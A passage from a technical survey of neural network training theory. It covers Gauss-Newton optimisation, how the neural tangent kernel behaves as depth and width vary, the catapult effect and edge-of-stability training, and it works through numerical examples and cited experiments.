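When they trained on a fixed set of 1,024 images, using all of them at every step, Gauss-Newton was much faster than Adam and SGD, as the theory predicts. On the complete datasets with batches of 1,024, Gauss-Newton made good progress at first and then stalled. Adam reached a lower loss on both the training and test data, and on CIFAR-10 even SGD eventually overtook Gauss-Newton. Early in training, each Gauss-Newton step cut the loss on its own batch far more than an Adam or SGD step did, but the improvement did not carry over to other batches. Smaller learning rates and weight decay did not help.

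Buffelli and colleagues also measured how similar the tangent kernel and the outputs of the hidden layers stayed to their starting values on CIFAR-10. Both stayed almost unchanged under Gauss-Newton, although the weights moved, whereas both changed considerably under Adam. They conclude that Gauss-Newton stayed in the lazy regime and that the lack of feature learning explains its poor test results.

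An unchanged kernel cannot be the only reason for the stall, because the kernel and the hidden layers changed just as little under SGD, which still overtook Gauss-Newton on CIFAR-10.

Another possible reason is the choice of J⁺. Many matrices satisfy JJ⁺ = I, and the one that Buffelli and colleagues used for the whole network need not give the shortest step. They prove that with small steps the choice does not affect the training loss when the batch is the whole training set. But it can change predictions for inputs outside the batch, which in mini-batch training include most of the training set. In the two-sample example, adding a multiple of (1, −1, 1) to the step leaves both training outputs unchanged but shifts the prediction for an input with gradient (0, 1, 0).

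The method also has no simple way to include damping, which Buffelli and colleagues list as a limitation. Cai and colleagues used both the shortest step and damping, and their test loss on X-rays was lower than SGD's. The two studies also differ in architecture, loss function and batch size, so comparing them does not show which difference matters. Together, they are evidence against undamped mini-batch Gauss-Newton more than against Gauss-Newton in general.

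### Step size and feature learning

Arbel, Menegaux and Wolinski (2023), in *Rethinking Gauss-Newton for learning over-parameterized models*, found that Gauss-Newton can learn features if its steps are small. They studied networks with one hidden layer and mean-field scaling, under which G can change however wide the network is.

Their theorem for Gauss-Newton flow does not require G to stay near its starting value. The loss converges exponentially unless the flow breaks down in finite time, which can happen only if G becomes singular. To rule this out, they assume that at the start the hidden units respond differently enough to the training inputs and the output weights are close to values that fit the data. Training the output weights alone beforehand can bring them close enough. Like the local condition for gradient flow, this assumption requires a small starting error, so the theorem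 does not show that the network learns useful features.

In their experiments, a small "teacher" network with five ReLU units labelled 500 random ten-dimensional inputs, and a "student" network with 5,000 units was trained on the labelled data. With large starting weights, neither Gauss-Newton nor gradient descent did better on test data than a model with frozen hidden weights. Both beat that model when the starting weights were small, so they had learned features.

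Larger steps improved the features learned by gradient descent but worsened those learned by Gauss-Newton. With the smallest steps, Gauss-Newton sometimes learned better features than gradient descent, although its output layer was still poorly trained. Refitting that layer afterwards reduced the test error. Getting good features from Gauss-Newton therefore meant giving up much of its speed.

For the network f = uv, the step size can change which solution Gauss-Newton reaches. From (0.1, 0) with target 1, a full step adds 10 to v and reaches the solution (0.1, 10). This is also the solution of the linearised model, which fits the sample by changing only v. With very small steps, Gauss-Newton follows the same path as gradient flow, because for a single sample G is a number that affects only the speed. Training then ends near (1, 1), as before.

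Buffelli and colleagues tried small steps and small starting weights in their deeper networks and did not see the same benefit. Switching from Adam to Gauss-Newton partway through training did not fix the stall either.

Jiang and colleagues tried the opposite order, starting with a second-order method and then switching to a first-order one. They multiplied a network's starting weights by 8, which delays generalisation on MNIST until long after the network has fitted its training data, an effect known as grokking. The Levenberg-Marquardt method shortened the delay but ended with lower test accuracy than Adam. The accuracy recovered when they switched to a first-order method such as Adam after the lazy phase. They propose that Gauss-Newton methods move quickly through the lazy phase but do not easily leave it. This fits the evidence from Buffelli and colleagues, though the experiment does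 not isolate why the switch helps.

### Full Gauss-Newton on language models

The Gram form has no advantage for language models, because they have too many outputs. A language model scores every entry in its vocabulary at every position, so with a vocabulary of 32,000, a single passage of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) has 33 million outputs. For a model with 45 million parameters, G would then be about half as large as JᵀJ.

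Abreu, Kakade and colleagues (2025), in *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs*, ran full Gauss-Newton without forming either matrix. At each step they replaced the model by its linearisation at the current parameters and the loss by a quadratic approximation, and minimised the result with Muon. They then searched for the best new parameters along the line from the current parameters to the minimiser. They trained models with 45 million and 150 million parameters, and started every run after a short warm-up with AdamW, a variant of Adam.

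With very large batches, Gauss-Newton reached a validation loss of 3.25 in 54 steps. SOAP, the best existing optimiser they tested, needed 292. A version of Gauss-Newton that ignored interactions between layers needed 78, so most of the benefit did not depend on the full matrix. With batches of up to 4 million tokens, Gauss-Newton and SOAP performed about equally well.

Each of the 54 steps used 240 million tokens and contained about 1,800 smaller Muon steps on the linearised model, so the step count does not measure computing time. Abreu and colleagues present the study as an estimate of what better optimisers could achieve. Their implementation is about 1.5 times slower than standard training.

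Unlike in the CIFAR-10 experiments, progress on one batch carried over to new data. Batch size probably explains the difference. A batch of 1,024 images with ten classes has about 10,000 outputs, and a network with 147 million parameters can fit them all in one step without learning anything useful for other images. A batch of 240 million tokens has far more outputs than the language model has parameters, so no step can fit it exactly. G is then singular, and the convergence theorems of Cai and colleagues and of Zhang and colleagues do not apply.

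## Depth against width: when the Gram matrix fluctuates and moves

The infinite-width theorem of Jacot and colleagues fixes the depth H and lets the width m go to infinity, so H/m goes to zero. For fully connected ReLU networks, this ratio largely determines how close G is to its limit. If depth and width grow together, G stays random at initialisation and can change during training, however many parameters the network has. Finite-width theorems can also hide the effect of H/m. Seleznova and Kutyniok (2020) point out in *Analyzing Finite Neural Networks* that the bound of Arora and colleagues for deep ReLU networks needs a width of order H⁶ log H, so it applies only where H/m is already small.

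Randomness in G at initialisation and change in G during training are separate effects. G could start far from the limiting matrix and stay fixed throughout training. The errors would then follow the exponential solution, but at rates that vary between initialisations. G could also start exactly at the limit and then move during training.

### Randomness at initialisation

Suppose the weights have variance 2/m, the usual choice for ReLU. Each layer then multiplies the squared length of the hidden vector by a random factor with mean 1 and variance 5/m. The mean square of this factor is 1 + 5/m, and over H layers the product has mean square

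(1 + 5/m)^H ≈ exp(5H/m)

Backpropagated gradients are multiplied by factors of the same kind. If the depth H is fixed, the product of these factors tends to 1 as the width m grows. If H/m is fixed instead, the product stays equally random, so a network with 100 layers of width 1,000 is as random as one with 10 layers of width 100.

The average of such a product is also misleading. At H/m = 1, the mean squared length is the same after the last layer as before the first, but in a typical network the squared length shrinks to about 8% of its starting value. A few networks with very large values keep the mean unchanged.

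Hanin and Nica (2019), in *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved the corresponding result for G. Let g be a diagonal entry of G, the squared length of the output gradient at one input, and let E stand for the average over random starts. Up to constants that do not depend on H or m,

E[g²] / E[g]² ≈ exp(5H/m)

The ratio would be 1 if g were the same for every start. Seleznova and Kutyniok (2022), in *Neural Tangent Kernel Beyond the Infinite-Width Limit*, found its exact limit as depth and width grow together. Writing q for H/m, and assuming that the input dimension is much smaller than the width, it is

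exp(5q)/(2q) × (1 − (1 − exp(−4q))/(4q))

This is smaller than exp(5q) because G adds up contributions from all the layers, and these only partly fluctuate together.

| H/m | Example | exp(5H/m) | Exact ratio | Standard deviation of g, relative to its mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 layers of width 1,000 | 1.05 | 1.04 | 19% |
| 0.1 | 100 layers of width 1,000 | 1.65 | 1.45 | 67% |
| 0.5 | 100 layers of width 200 | 12.2 | 6.9 | 240% |
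| 1 | 200 layers of width 200 | 148 | 56 | 740% |

The standard deviation exceeds the mean when the width is less than about 5.4 times the depth. Seleznova and Kutyniok sampled 500 random initialisations for each of many networks with widths of 100, 200 and 500, and the measured ratios closely matched their theory.

If the layers have different widths, the sum of 1/m over the layers replaces H/m. One layer of width 10 therefore adds as much randomness as 100 layers of width 1,000.

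A random diagonal does not by itself make G ill-conditioned. If a single random factor multiplied the whole matrix, it would change the training time but not the ratios between the eigenvalues. The theorem of Hanin and Nica covers only diagonal entries. Seleznova and Kutyniok bound the off-diagonal entries, but they note that their bound is too loose to show that G is nearly deterministic. Large H/m does, however, rule out the usual first step of a convergence proof, which is to show that G starts close to a fixed matrix.

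### Change in the first step

Hanin and Nica also calculated how much g changes in the first step of training, for the square loss and a single sample. With step size η and input dimension d, the average change relative to the average of g is, again up to constants,

η × H²/(md) × exp(5H/m)

At fixed depth this falls as 1/m, in line with the earlier theory, but it does not shrink if depth, width and input dimension grow in proportion.

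The formula depends on more than H/m. For MNIST images, which have 784 pixels, it gives 0.002η for 10 layers of width 100 and 0.02η for 100 layers of width 1,000, although H/m is 0.1 in both networks. The average of g grows in proportion to H, so the largest stable step size falls in proportion to 1/H. If each network uses a step size proportional to that limit, the difference disappears and only H/m matters.

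The result describes one training step, averaged over random initialisations, so it shows that G can move in a deep network but not how far it moves by the end of training. Hanin and others had earlier found that gradient-based training of fully connected ReLU networks becomes numerically unstable unless H/m is fairly small. Hanin and Nica therefore conjecture a regime of "weak feature learning", in which H/m is small enough for stable training but large enough for G to adapt to the data.

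Multiplying the output by a large constant makes training lazy, which reduces the movement of G. It does not change the randomness of G, because the constant cancels in E[g²]/E[g]².

### Ordered, critical and chaotic initialisation

The weight variance also matters. If it is c/m, each ReLU layer multiplies the average squared length of the backward gradient by c/2. Gradients vanish with depth when c < 2, which physicists call the ordered case, and explode when c > 2, the chaotic case. They call c = 2 critical, or the edge of chaos. Over 20 layers, c = 1 shrinks the squared gradient by a factor of a million, and c = 3 enlarges it by a factor of 3,300.

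Seleznova and Kutyniok proved that when depth and width grow in proportion, the randomness of g grows exponentially with H/m in the chaotic and critical cases but vanishes in the ordered case. Their networks have trainable biases that start at zero, and in the ordered case the bias gradients make up most of g. With c = 1, a layer's expected contribution halves with each step back from the output, so the last ten layers supply 99.9% of the total, however deep the network is.

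They also proved that the relative change in g during the first step tends to zero in the ordered case and to infinity in the chaotic case. The second limit assumes a fixed learning rate, at which exploding gradients would make training unstable.

In experiments from 2020, Seleznova and Kutyniok trained ReLU and tanh networks of width 256 on 128 MNIST images with the square loss, varying the depth and the weight variance. They tracked the relative change in G during training, ‖G − G₀‖/‖G₀‖, in the Frobenius norm.

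In the ordered phase, G changed little at any depth. In the chaotic phase, G stayed nearly constant in very shallow networks, but the change grew with depth and became large. Near the critical variance, G changed more than in the ordered phase, but the change stayed well below 100% even in deep networks.

Most of the 20-layer ordered networks, however, failed to reach a low training loss. This is because the off-diagonal entries of the limiting matrix approach the diagonal ones as depth increases in the ordered phase, and a matrix whose entries are all equal has rank 1. In the chaotic and critical phases, the off-diagonal entries stay clearly smaller and the limiting matrix is well conditioned. But in deep networks in those two phases, G is random and changes during training, so it is stable only in the ordered phase, where it is nearly singular.

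The experiment probably exaggerates the failure. All networks used a learning rate of 0.00001 for at most 100,000 steps, which is one unit of training time, so components with small eigenvalues had little time to shrink. G also changes little when a network barely trains. In the later experiments with the Adam optimiser, G changed noticeably even in an ordered network with 20 layers of width 300.

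### Corrections of order 1/m

For networks that are wide compared with their depth, the infinite-width theory is a first approximation that one can correct by expanding averages over random initialisations in powers of 1/m. The leading terms describe the infinite-width network. The terms of order 1/m describe the shift in G's mean, G's variance, its correlation with the outputs and the start of its movement during training.

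*Neural Tangent Kernel: A Survey* (2022) sets out the equations for the movement. Under gradient flow, each entry of G changes at a rate given by the residuals and a third-order kernel:

dGᵢⱼ/dt = −Σₖ Tᵢⱼₖ rₖ

Here Tᵢⱼₖ is the inner product of the gradient of Gᵢⱼ with the output gradient at sample k. T changes at a rate given by a fourth-order kernel, and so on without end. To use these equations, one has to truncate the hierarchy at some order.

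The network f = (1/√m) Σ aᵢwᵢ, a wide version of the earlier two-parameter network, shows where the factor 1/m comes from. With one sample, its Gram matrix G is the average of aᵢ² + wᵢ², and its third-order kernel is T = 4f/m, so G changes by an amount of order 1/m. If G starts at 2 and training raises the output from 0 to 1, G ends at 2.24 for m = 4 and at 2.01 for m = 100. The fourth-order kernel is 4G/m, a multiple of G, so in this case the equations close without any higher-order kernels.

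Deep nonlinear networks require much more algebra. Guillen, Misof and Gerken (2026), in *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams*, organise it with the diagrams physicists use for interacting particles. The outer points of their diagrams represent the quantities being averaged, such as G or the inputs to a layer's units. Fixed rules turn each diagram into a formula with a definite power of 1/m, and the sum over all allowed diagrams gives the correction. The resulting equations give the corrections at each layer in terms of those at the previous layer. To first order, calculating the movement of G requires only the third- and fourth-order kernels.

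To check the equations, Guillen and colleagues sampled 100,000 random networks at each of several widths, using the smooth activation GeLU, and averaged an off-diagonal entry of the fourth-layer kernel. The corrected prediction matched this average at widths of about 20 and above, and was closer to it than the infinite-width value was. The networks were untrained, so these checks don't test the predicted movement during training.

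They also proved that for ReLU the average of a diagonal entry equals its infinite-width value at every width. This agrees with Hanin and Nica, whose formula for the average depends on the depth but not the width. The infinite-width value can still be a poor estimate of the entry in any single network.

They also show that the critical weight variance still prevents exponential growth with depth at every order in 1/m. This is consistent with a variance that grows like exp(5H/m), because the growth at each order is only a power of H, and it takes infinitely many powers of H/m to make an exponential. The first-order correction is therefore reliable only when H/m is small. To first order, the ratio in the table above is 1 + 11q/3. This gives 1.37 at q = 0.1, where the exact value is 1.45, but 4.7 at q = 1, where the exact value is 56. Hanin and Nica suggest replacing expansions in 1/m by expansions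 in H/m. Huang and Deng's (2026) review of the field, *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, describes the effects of finite width and finite data as the key frontier beyond idealised limits.

### The limiting kernel at great depth

Infinite width removes the randomness, but great depth then makes the kernel nearly the same for every pair of different inputs. St-Arnaud and colleagues prove this for inputs of length 1 in a plain ReLU network without biases, taking the width to infinity first and then the depth. For any two different inputs, the kernel divided by its diagonal value tends to 1/4, with a gap of order 1/H at depth H.

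The value 1/4 follows from the recursion for the kernel. Each layer adds the inner product of the two hidden vectors, which approaches 1 as the vectors line up. Each layer also multiplies the sum from earlier layers by the fraction of active units the two inputs share, which is about 1 − 3/h at layer h. The contribution of layer h therefore shrinks to about (h/H)³ by layer H, and the average of this over all layers is 1/4.

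The limiting matrix, with 1 on the diagonal and 1/4 elsewhere, is well conditioned for training. Its smallest eigenvalue is 3/4, so gradient flow fits any labels quickly. But a new input has the same kernel value, 1/4, with every training sample. If the network's output starts at zero, kernel regression predicts

f(x) = (y₁ + … + yₙ)/(n + 3)

for every new input x. With 50 labels of 1 and 50 of 0, the prediction is 0.49 everywhere except at the training inputs, where it is exactly right.

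The kernel is far from the limit at ordinary depths. With eight layers of weights, the normalised kernel is about 0.31 for perpendicular inputs and 0.62 for inputs with inner product 0.9.

St-Arnaud and colleagues argue that the loss of information comes from taking the depth and the training time to infinity while the data stay fixed. One of the two observations behind their alternative is that, for close inputs, the kernel settles at 1/4 only when the depth is much larger than 1/√(1 − ρ), where ρ is the normalised inner product of the inputs after the first hidden layer. For inputs 1 degree apart, 1/√(1 − ρ) is about 80. As a dataset grows, new inputs tend to have closer neighbours in it, so the network can be deeper and still relate them to those neighbours.

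Inputs that are close together also make the smallest eigenvalue λmin tiny, and kernel regression divides by it. Stopping training at time t replaces the factor 1/λ by (1 − exp(−λt))/λ, which is at most t. St-Arnaud and colleagues therefore let t grow more slowly than 1/λmin.

They prove that with this joint scaling the prediction stays bounded in a suitable sense and still depends on the input. This is weaker than it may seem, because the bound grows in proportion to n and dependence on the input does not imply accuracy. Early stopping also leaves errors along the slowest eigenvectors, so the network no longer fits its training data exactly. The permitted depth may also hardly grow. In their example of a billion random inputs in 128 dimensions, 1/√(1 − ρ) is at most about 1.4. They also take H/m to be zero, so their analysis does not cover the randomness that Hanin and Nica found.

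St-Arnaud and colleagues also support their measurements of the last hidden layer with a theorem. For a network with the usual 1/√m scaling, they prove that the inner product of two inputs' last hidden vectors changes during training with probability 1, even as the width m goes to infinity. G can still stay constant because it contains this inner product divided by m, and training changes the inner product, which is a sum over m units, by an amount of order 1.

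### A kernel built from depth

In *Depth-induced NTK*, Tian, Liang and colleagues (2025) change the architecture so that a limit exists as the depth goes to infinity. Evenly spaced hidden layers connect directly to the output through fixed weights of 1, so the output is a sum over many layers. If distant layers are nearly independent, a version of the central limit theorem applies to this sum, much as the ordinary theorem applies to the sum over units in a wide layer.

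They define a kernel from rescaled gradients of this network and prove that it has a limit at infinite depth. Its smallest eigenvalue grows at least in proportion to the input dimension, and under certain conditions the kernel stays constant during training. On benchmark datasets, it performed about as well as the usual infinite-width kernel.

These conditions limit how far the result applies to ordinary deep networks. To keep distant layers nearly independent, Tian and colleagues require each layer to multiply the difference between any two inputs by at most a fixed factor ε < 1, though they describe the limit of 1 as a convenience for the proofs. A square Gaussian weight matrix with the usual scaling has norm about 2, so standard initialisation does not meet this requirement for ReLU or tanh. With ε = 0.9, at most about 0.5% of the difference between two inputs remains after 50 layers,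 so most of the information about the input must reach the output through the earliest shortcuts.

### How depth can lower the rank of the Jacobian

Depth can also lower the rank of J and so make G exactly singular. Chen and Moore (2025), in *Zero Loss Guarantees and Explicit Minimizers for Generic Overparametrized Deep Learning Networks*, study this in a setting where depth is unnecessary. The layers have more units than there are samples, and the training inputs are linearly independent, so linear regression could fit any labels. The Jacobian of linear regression has full rank at every parameter setting.

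Adding hidden layers creates more ways for J to lose full rank. If one ReLU layer outputs zero on all the training data, every sample produces the same output and the same gradient, so J has rank at most 1. With a smooth, strictly increasing activation, the same happens when all weights and biases are zero. Even when J has full rank, the first layer's gradient includes a factor of the activation's derivative for each hidden layer. If each derivative is 0.1, ten hidden layers multiply the gradient by 10⁻¹⁰.

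Chen and Moore also guarantee that, for smooth, strictly increasing activations, J has full rank whenever the inputs are linearly independent and every weight matrix after the first has full rank. With one hidden layer and a single output, the condition on the weights fails only if all the output weights are zero, which gradient flow is very unlikely to reach in a wide network.

In the smooth case, the parameter settings where J loses rank typically have zero volume, so gradient descent with finite steps almost surely jumps over them. Chen and Moore warn that gradient flow may no longer describe the training path after such a jump, because the flow would have changed direction or stopped there. A ReLU layer that is off for all the data is harder to escape, since small changes to the weights leave it off.

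## What the Gram matrix does in practical training

The convergence theorems assume very wide networks and very small steps, which keep G nearly constant. Practical networks are far narrower and train with far larger steps, so G's behaviour in them has to be measured. In standard image classifiers, G changes quickly during the first few epochs and slowly afterwards. Large steps can change G substantially even in a network wide enough to keep G nearly constant when the steps are small.

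### Measuring change in the kernel

The relative change ‖G − G₀‖/‖G₀‖ mixes growth in the size of G with changes in its pattern. If every entry doubles, the relative change is 100%, but the only effect on gradient flow is that training runs twice as fast. Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, used a distance that ignores overall size. For the Gram matrices G and G′ at two moments in training, it is

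S(G, G′) = 1 − ⟨G, G′⟩ / (‖G‖ ‖G′‖)

Here ⟨G, G′⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖G‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries. The distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two matrices, treated as vectors.

The table compares the two measures for the earlier two-sample matrix, with 2 on the diagonal, 1 elsewhere and eigenvalues 3 and 1.

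| New matrix | Eigenvalues | Relative change | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 on the diagonal, 2 elsewhere | 6 and 2 | 100% | 0 |
| 2 on the diagonal, 0 elsewhere | 2 and 2 | 45% | 0.11 |
| 2 on the diagonal, −1 elsewhere | 3 and 1 | 89% | 0.40 |

The matrix in the last row has the original eigenvalues with the eigenvectors swapped. The worst-case convergence rate is unchanged, but the network now learns the difference between the two labels quickly and their average slowly. G can therefore be well-conditioned even when the cosine distance is large.

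A small distance does not guarantee good conditioning either, because large eigenvalues dominate the Frobenius norm. Of the three MNIST eigenvalues that Jacot and colleagues reported, the first accounts for 99.9% of the sum of squares. The smallest eigenvalue could fall to zero with almost no effect on the distance.

### Fast change at first, slow change later

Fort and colleagues trained ResNet-20, a residual network with 20 layers, on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. They used SGD with momentum and a starting learning rate of 0.1. To measure how fast the kernel changed, they computed the cosine distance between kernels 0.4 epochs apart and divided it by 0.4. They call this rate the kernel velocity.

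The kernel's velocity fell steeply in the first two or three epochs and then settled at a low but nonzero value. The same pattern appeared in a run with a constant learning rate, so it does not depend on the late learning-rate decay in standard training schedules, which could by itself slow the kernel. Fort and colleagues also found it in a wider residual network, a small convolutional network and ResNet-20 without batch normalisation.

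Fort and colleagues copied a network at different points in training, trained the two copies on different random batches, and measured the error along the straight line between their final weights. A barrier of high error separated the two results when the copies were made at the very start, but it had almost disappeared when they were made after two or three epochs. The barrier fell during the fast phase, together with the kernel velocity, although this correlation does not show that one causes the other.

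G can still be moving late in training even when its velocity is low. For small angles, the cosine distance is about half the square of the angle, so the distances over short intervals can add up to much less than the distance over the whole period. If G turns by 0.1 radians in the same direction in each of ten intervals, the distance over each interval is only 0.005, but the distance from the first matrix to the last is 0.46.

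### Freezing the kernel partway through

Fort and colleagues measured how much accuracy a network loses if its kernel stays constant. They trained a network normally up to a chosen epoch, replaced it with its linearisation at that point and continued training the linear model, whose kernel cannot change. Linearising at epoch 0 gives the model of the infinite-width theory, but with the kernel of a finite network.

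The kernel at initialisation performed poorly. Freezing the kernel after three or four epochs of normal training gave an error at least three times lower. Freezing it after 30 to 90 epochs, or 15–45% of the full 200-epoch run, gave about the same error as training the full network for all 200.

The linearised models trained at a learning rate of 0.001, which could by itself explain some of their disadvantage. Fort and colleagues therefore also continued training the ordinary network at 0.001. It still beat the linearised model when both started within the first few epochs, but not when they started later, so the early change in G is useful even when the steps are small.

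Fort and colleagues stopped linearised training at the point of lowest test error, which favours the linear model and makes the late kernel look better than it otherwise might. In the wider residual network, they also put the trained linear model's weights back into the original network, and its accuracy did not improve. So a frozen kernel can make good predictions even where the linearisation no longer describes the network it came from.

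These results support the view that G is nearly constant late in training, in the sense that training can then be completed with a fixed kernel. They contradict constancy from initialisation, which the theorems of Du and colleagues require. Fort and colleagues did not track the smallest eigenvalue of G, so their results do not show whether G stays positive definite.

### Testing the conditions of a theorem

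Zhang and colleagues proved that natural gradient descent converges fast if J has full row rank at the start and changes little within a certain ball. Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi (2023) tested both conditions in *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks*, checking the second at random points on the surface of the ball.

The first test used a two-layer ReLU network and 16 two-dimensional inputs. The smallest eigenvalue of G rose sharply at a width of about 500, so the first condition was easy to meet. The second condition failed at every width tested, up to 10 million. The change in J shrank only as m^(−1/6), where m is the width, so halving the change requires a network 64 times as wide.

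Much of this failure comes from the choice of data. After normalisation, the 16 inputs lie on a quarter of a circle, and the closest two are typically about a third of a degree apart. By the earlier two-input formula, λ0 is at most about 0.001. With constants set to 1, the theorem's required width n⁴/λ0⁴ is about 7 × 10¹⁶, so the theorem gives no reason to expect stability at a width of 10 million.

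On 400 images from CIFAR-10, a ten-layer residual network had a full-rank Jacobian even when narrow. But the change in the Jacobian was many orders of magnitude too large to meet the theorem's conditions at every width Wenger and colleagues could test, and adding images made the problem worse. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so fast training may still be possible, though the theorem cannot explain it.

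Wenger and colleagues also tested whether wider networks forget less of earlier tasks when trained on a new one, as they should if their weights barely move. In two-layer networks, forgetting decreased with width, and the relative movement of the weights approached zero. In wide residual networks trained to high accuracy on each task, forgetting did not decrease with width, and the weights kept moving substantially. Networks trained for only a few epochs seemed to forget less as they got wider, but mainly because they had learned less in the first place.

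*Bias-Only Training Dynamics in ReLU Networks* proves that G stays nearly constant in wide networks with one hidden layer when only the hidden biases are trained. As in the two-layer theorem of Du and colleagues, G changes only when a unit switches on or off, and the fraction of units that switch over a fixed training time is at most of order 1/√m.

Practitioners sometimes fine-tune large pretrained models by changing only the biases. The theorem does not show that G is stable during this kind of fine-tuning, because it covers only networks with a single hidden layer and random starting weights.

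### The stability limit

For the loss ½(r₁² + … + rₙ²) and a constant G, each gradient step multiplies an error component by 1 − ηλ, so training is stable only if every eigenvalue of G satisfies

λ < 2/η

Dividing the loss by n changes the factor to 1 − ηλ/n and the limit on the eigenvalues of G to 2n/η. For the undivided loss, standard momentum with parameter β raises the limit to (2 + 2β)/η, or 3.8/η for the common choice β = 0.9.

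Many papers state the limit in terms of sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the loss Hessian. For the square loss, sharpness equals the largest eigenvalue of G at any solution with zero error, and in practice the two are usually close during training too.

### The catapult effect

If G starts above the limit, a model with a constant G diverges. A real network may not. Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, showed why with the network f = (1/√m) Σ uᵢvᵢ, trained on one sample with label 0. Its Gram matrix is the single number G = (1/m) Σ (uᵢ² + vᵢ²), and one step of gradient descent gives exactly

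f(k+1) = (1 − ηG + η²f²/m) f

G(k+1) = G + (ηf²/m)(ηG − 4)

In the second equation, G falls whenever ηG is below 4. The fall is negligible in a wide network as long as f² is much smaller than m. But if ηG is between 2 and 4, f grows exponentially, and G drops quickly once f² is comparable to m. Once G is below 2/η, the error starts to shrink permanently.

The table shows a training run for a network with m = 100 and η = 1.2, so the limit 2/η is 1.67. The last column shows the same run with G frozen.

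| Step | f | Loss | G | Loss with G frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.87 | 1.75 | 1.94 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 2.79 | 3.90 | 1.75 | 7.4 |
| 6 | 2.16 | 2.33 | 1.38 | 28 |
| 8 | 0.61 | 0.18 | 1.20 | 109 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.006 | 1.19 | 418 |

Lewkowycz and colleagues call this the catapult effect. It occurs when η is between 2/G and 4/G at the start of training. A wide network stays in the lazy regime below that range, and training diverges above it.

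Greater width delays the effect but does not prevent it. The output has to grow to order √m, which takes a number of steps proportional to log m. With a growth factor of 1.4 per step, a network with a million units needs about 20 steps. The infinite-width theorems do not cover this case, because they assume small steps or gradient flow. *Catapult Dynamics and Phase Transitions in Quadratic Nets* (2023) proves that the effect occurs in two broader classes of model by showing that, for some step sizes above the limit, the weights shrink whenever the loss becomes large.

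Lewkowycz and colleagues found the same behaviour in a fully connected network on MNIST and a wide residual network on CIFAR-10, both trained with the square loss. The loss rose for fewer than ten steps, and the largest eigenvalue of G ended below the limit. ReLU networks trained successfully with step sizes up to about 12/λmax, where λmax is the largest eigenvalue at the start of training, compared with 4/λmax in the simple model.

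Lewkowycz and colleagues found that, for a fixed number of steps, test accuracy was best at step sizes above 2/λmax. That comparison favours large steps, because small ones cover less training time (step size multiplied by number of steps). When every run had the same total training time, a convolutional network did equally well at all stable step sizes. The wide residual network still did best above 2/λmax, provided all runs ended at the same small step size.

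After the catapult, G can become nearly constant again. Lewkowycz and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer on 512 MNIST images and linearised it after ten steps. The linear model matched the full network's accuracy for step sizes up to about 4/λmax. In this experiment and those of Fort and colleagues, a fixed kernel worked well when it was taken after some training rather than at initialisation.

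### The edge of stability

Sharpness often reaches the limit during training even when it starts well below it. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, trained many networks with gradient descent on the full training set. The sharpness tended to rise until it reached 2/η and then hovered at or just above that value. The loss went up and down from step to step but kept falling over longer periods. They observed this in fully connected and convolutional networks and in a transformer trained on a text dataset.

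In experiments that lowered the step size partway through a run, the sharpness rose again and stopped at the new limit. The step size therefore holds back an increase that would otherwise continue.

When Cohen and colleagues approximated gradient flow for a 19-layer VGG network on CIFAR-10, the sharpness rose from about 6 to 2,228. For the sharpness to stay below the limit throughout training, gradient descent would need a step size below 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. With η = 0.16, the network finished training in 329 steps. The limit at that step size is 12.5, so the large steps kept the sharpness far below the 2,228 reached under gradient flow.

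Training at the edge of stability conflicts with the form of the convergence theorems as well as with their constants. A bound such as (1 − ηλ0/2)^k, applied at every step, means that the loss never rises. At the edge of stability the loss rises repeatedly, so proving convergence there requires a different argument.

Cohen and colleagues also found that the theory does better under some conditions. The sharpness rose less in wide networks, as the infinite-width limit suggests, and also in shallow networks and on easy or small datasets. In these cases, a step size small enough to avoid the edge of stability may be practical.

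With cross-entropy loss, sharpness and the largest eigenvalue of G can move in opposite directions. Sharpness usually fell near the end of training, because the second derivative of the loss shrinks as the classifier becomes more confident. The largest eigenvalue of G kept rising, consistent with the growing kernel values that Yu and colleagues measured. With small random batches, sharpness did not settle at a predictable value, though large steps and small batches both kept it lower.

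### How oscillation lowers the largest eigenvalue

The network f = uv shows how gradient descent can leave a region where G is too large. With target 1 and η = 0.5, the limit on G is 4. Training starts at (u, v) = (2.2, 0.46), close to a solution where G is about 5. The error r changes sign at every step and grows in size from 0.01 to 0.91 in 11 steps. Each step multiplies u² − v² by 1 − η²r², so these oscillations bring u and v closer in size. Among the solutions uv = 1, G is smallest when u and v are equal in size. Training converges to a solution where G is 2.9.

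MacDonald and Vidal (2026), in *Dynamics of Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Near a Manifold*, prove a general version for the square loss with any number of samples. Near the flattest solutions, gradient descent oscillates across the surface of solutions while drifting along it towards lower sharpness, at a speed proportional to the square of the oscillation. The critical step size is 2/λ*, where λ* is the sharpness of the flattest solutions nearby. For f = uv with target 1, λ* is 2, so the critical step size is 1.

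| Step size | Result near the flattest solutions | Example with f = uv |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2/λ* | Exponential convergence, usually to a solution that is not the flattest | η = 0.5 ends at G = 2.9 |
| Equal to 2/λ* | Convergence to a flattest solution, with the distance shrinking like 1/√k after k steps | η = 1 approaches (1, 1) |
| Slightly above 2/λ* | Permanent alternation between two points | η = 1.1 alternates between (0.81, 0.81) and (1.12, 1.12) |

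Their theorem assumes that J has full row rank at every solution, which makes G positive definite there, but G does not have to stay constant. Further assumptions concern the largest eigenvalue and the shape of the set of flattest solutions. MacDonald and Vidal verify them for products of several weight matrices, which are deep networks without activation functions. The results are local and do not explain why sharpness rises earlier in training.

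In the example with η = 0.5, G ended well below the limit of 4, but deep networks usually end just below their limit. *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) constructs a simple function and proves why training on it also ends just below the limit from a large region of starting points.

### Large steps and the labels

The eigenvectors of G change as well. Jiang, Cohen and Li (2025), in *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel*, measured how well G matches the labels y using

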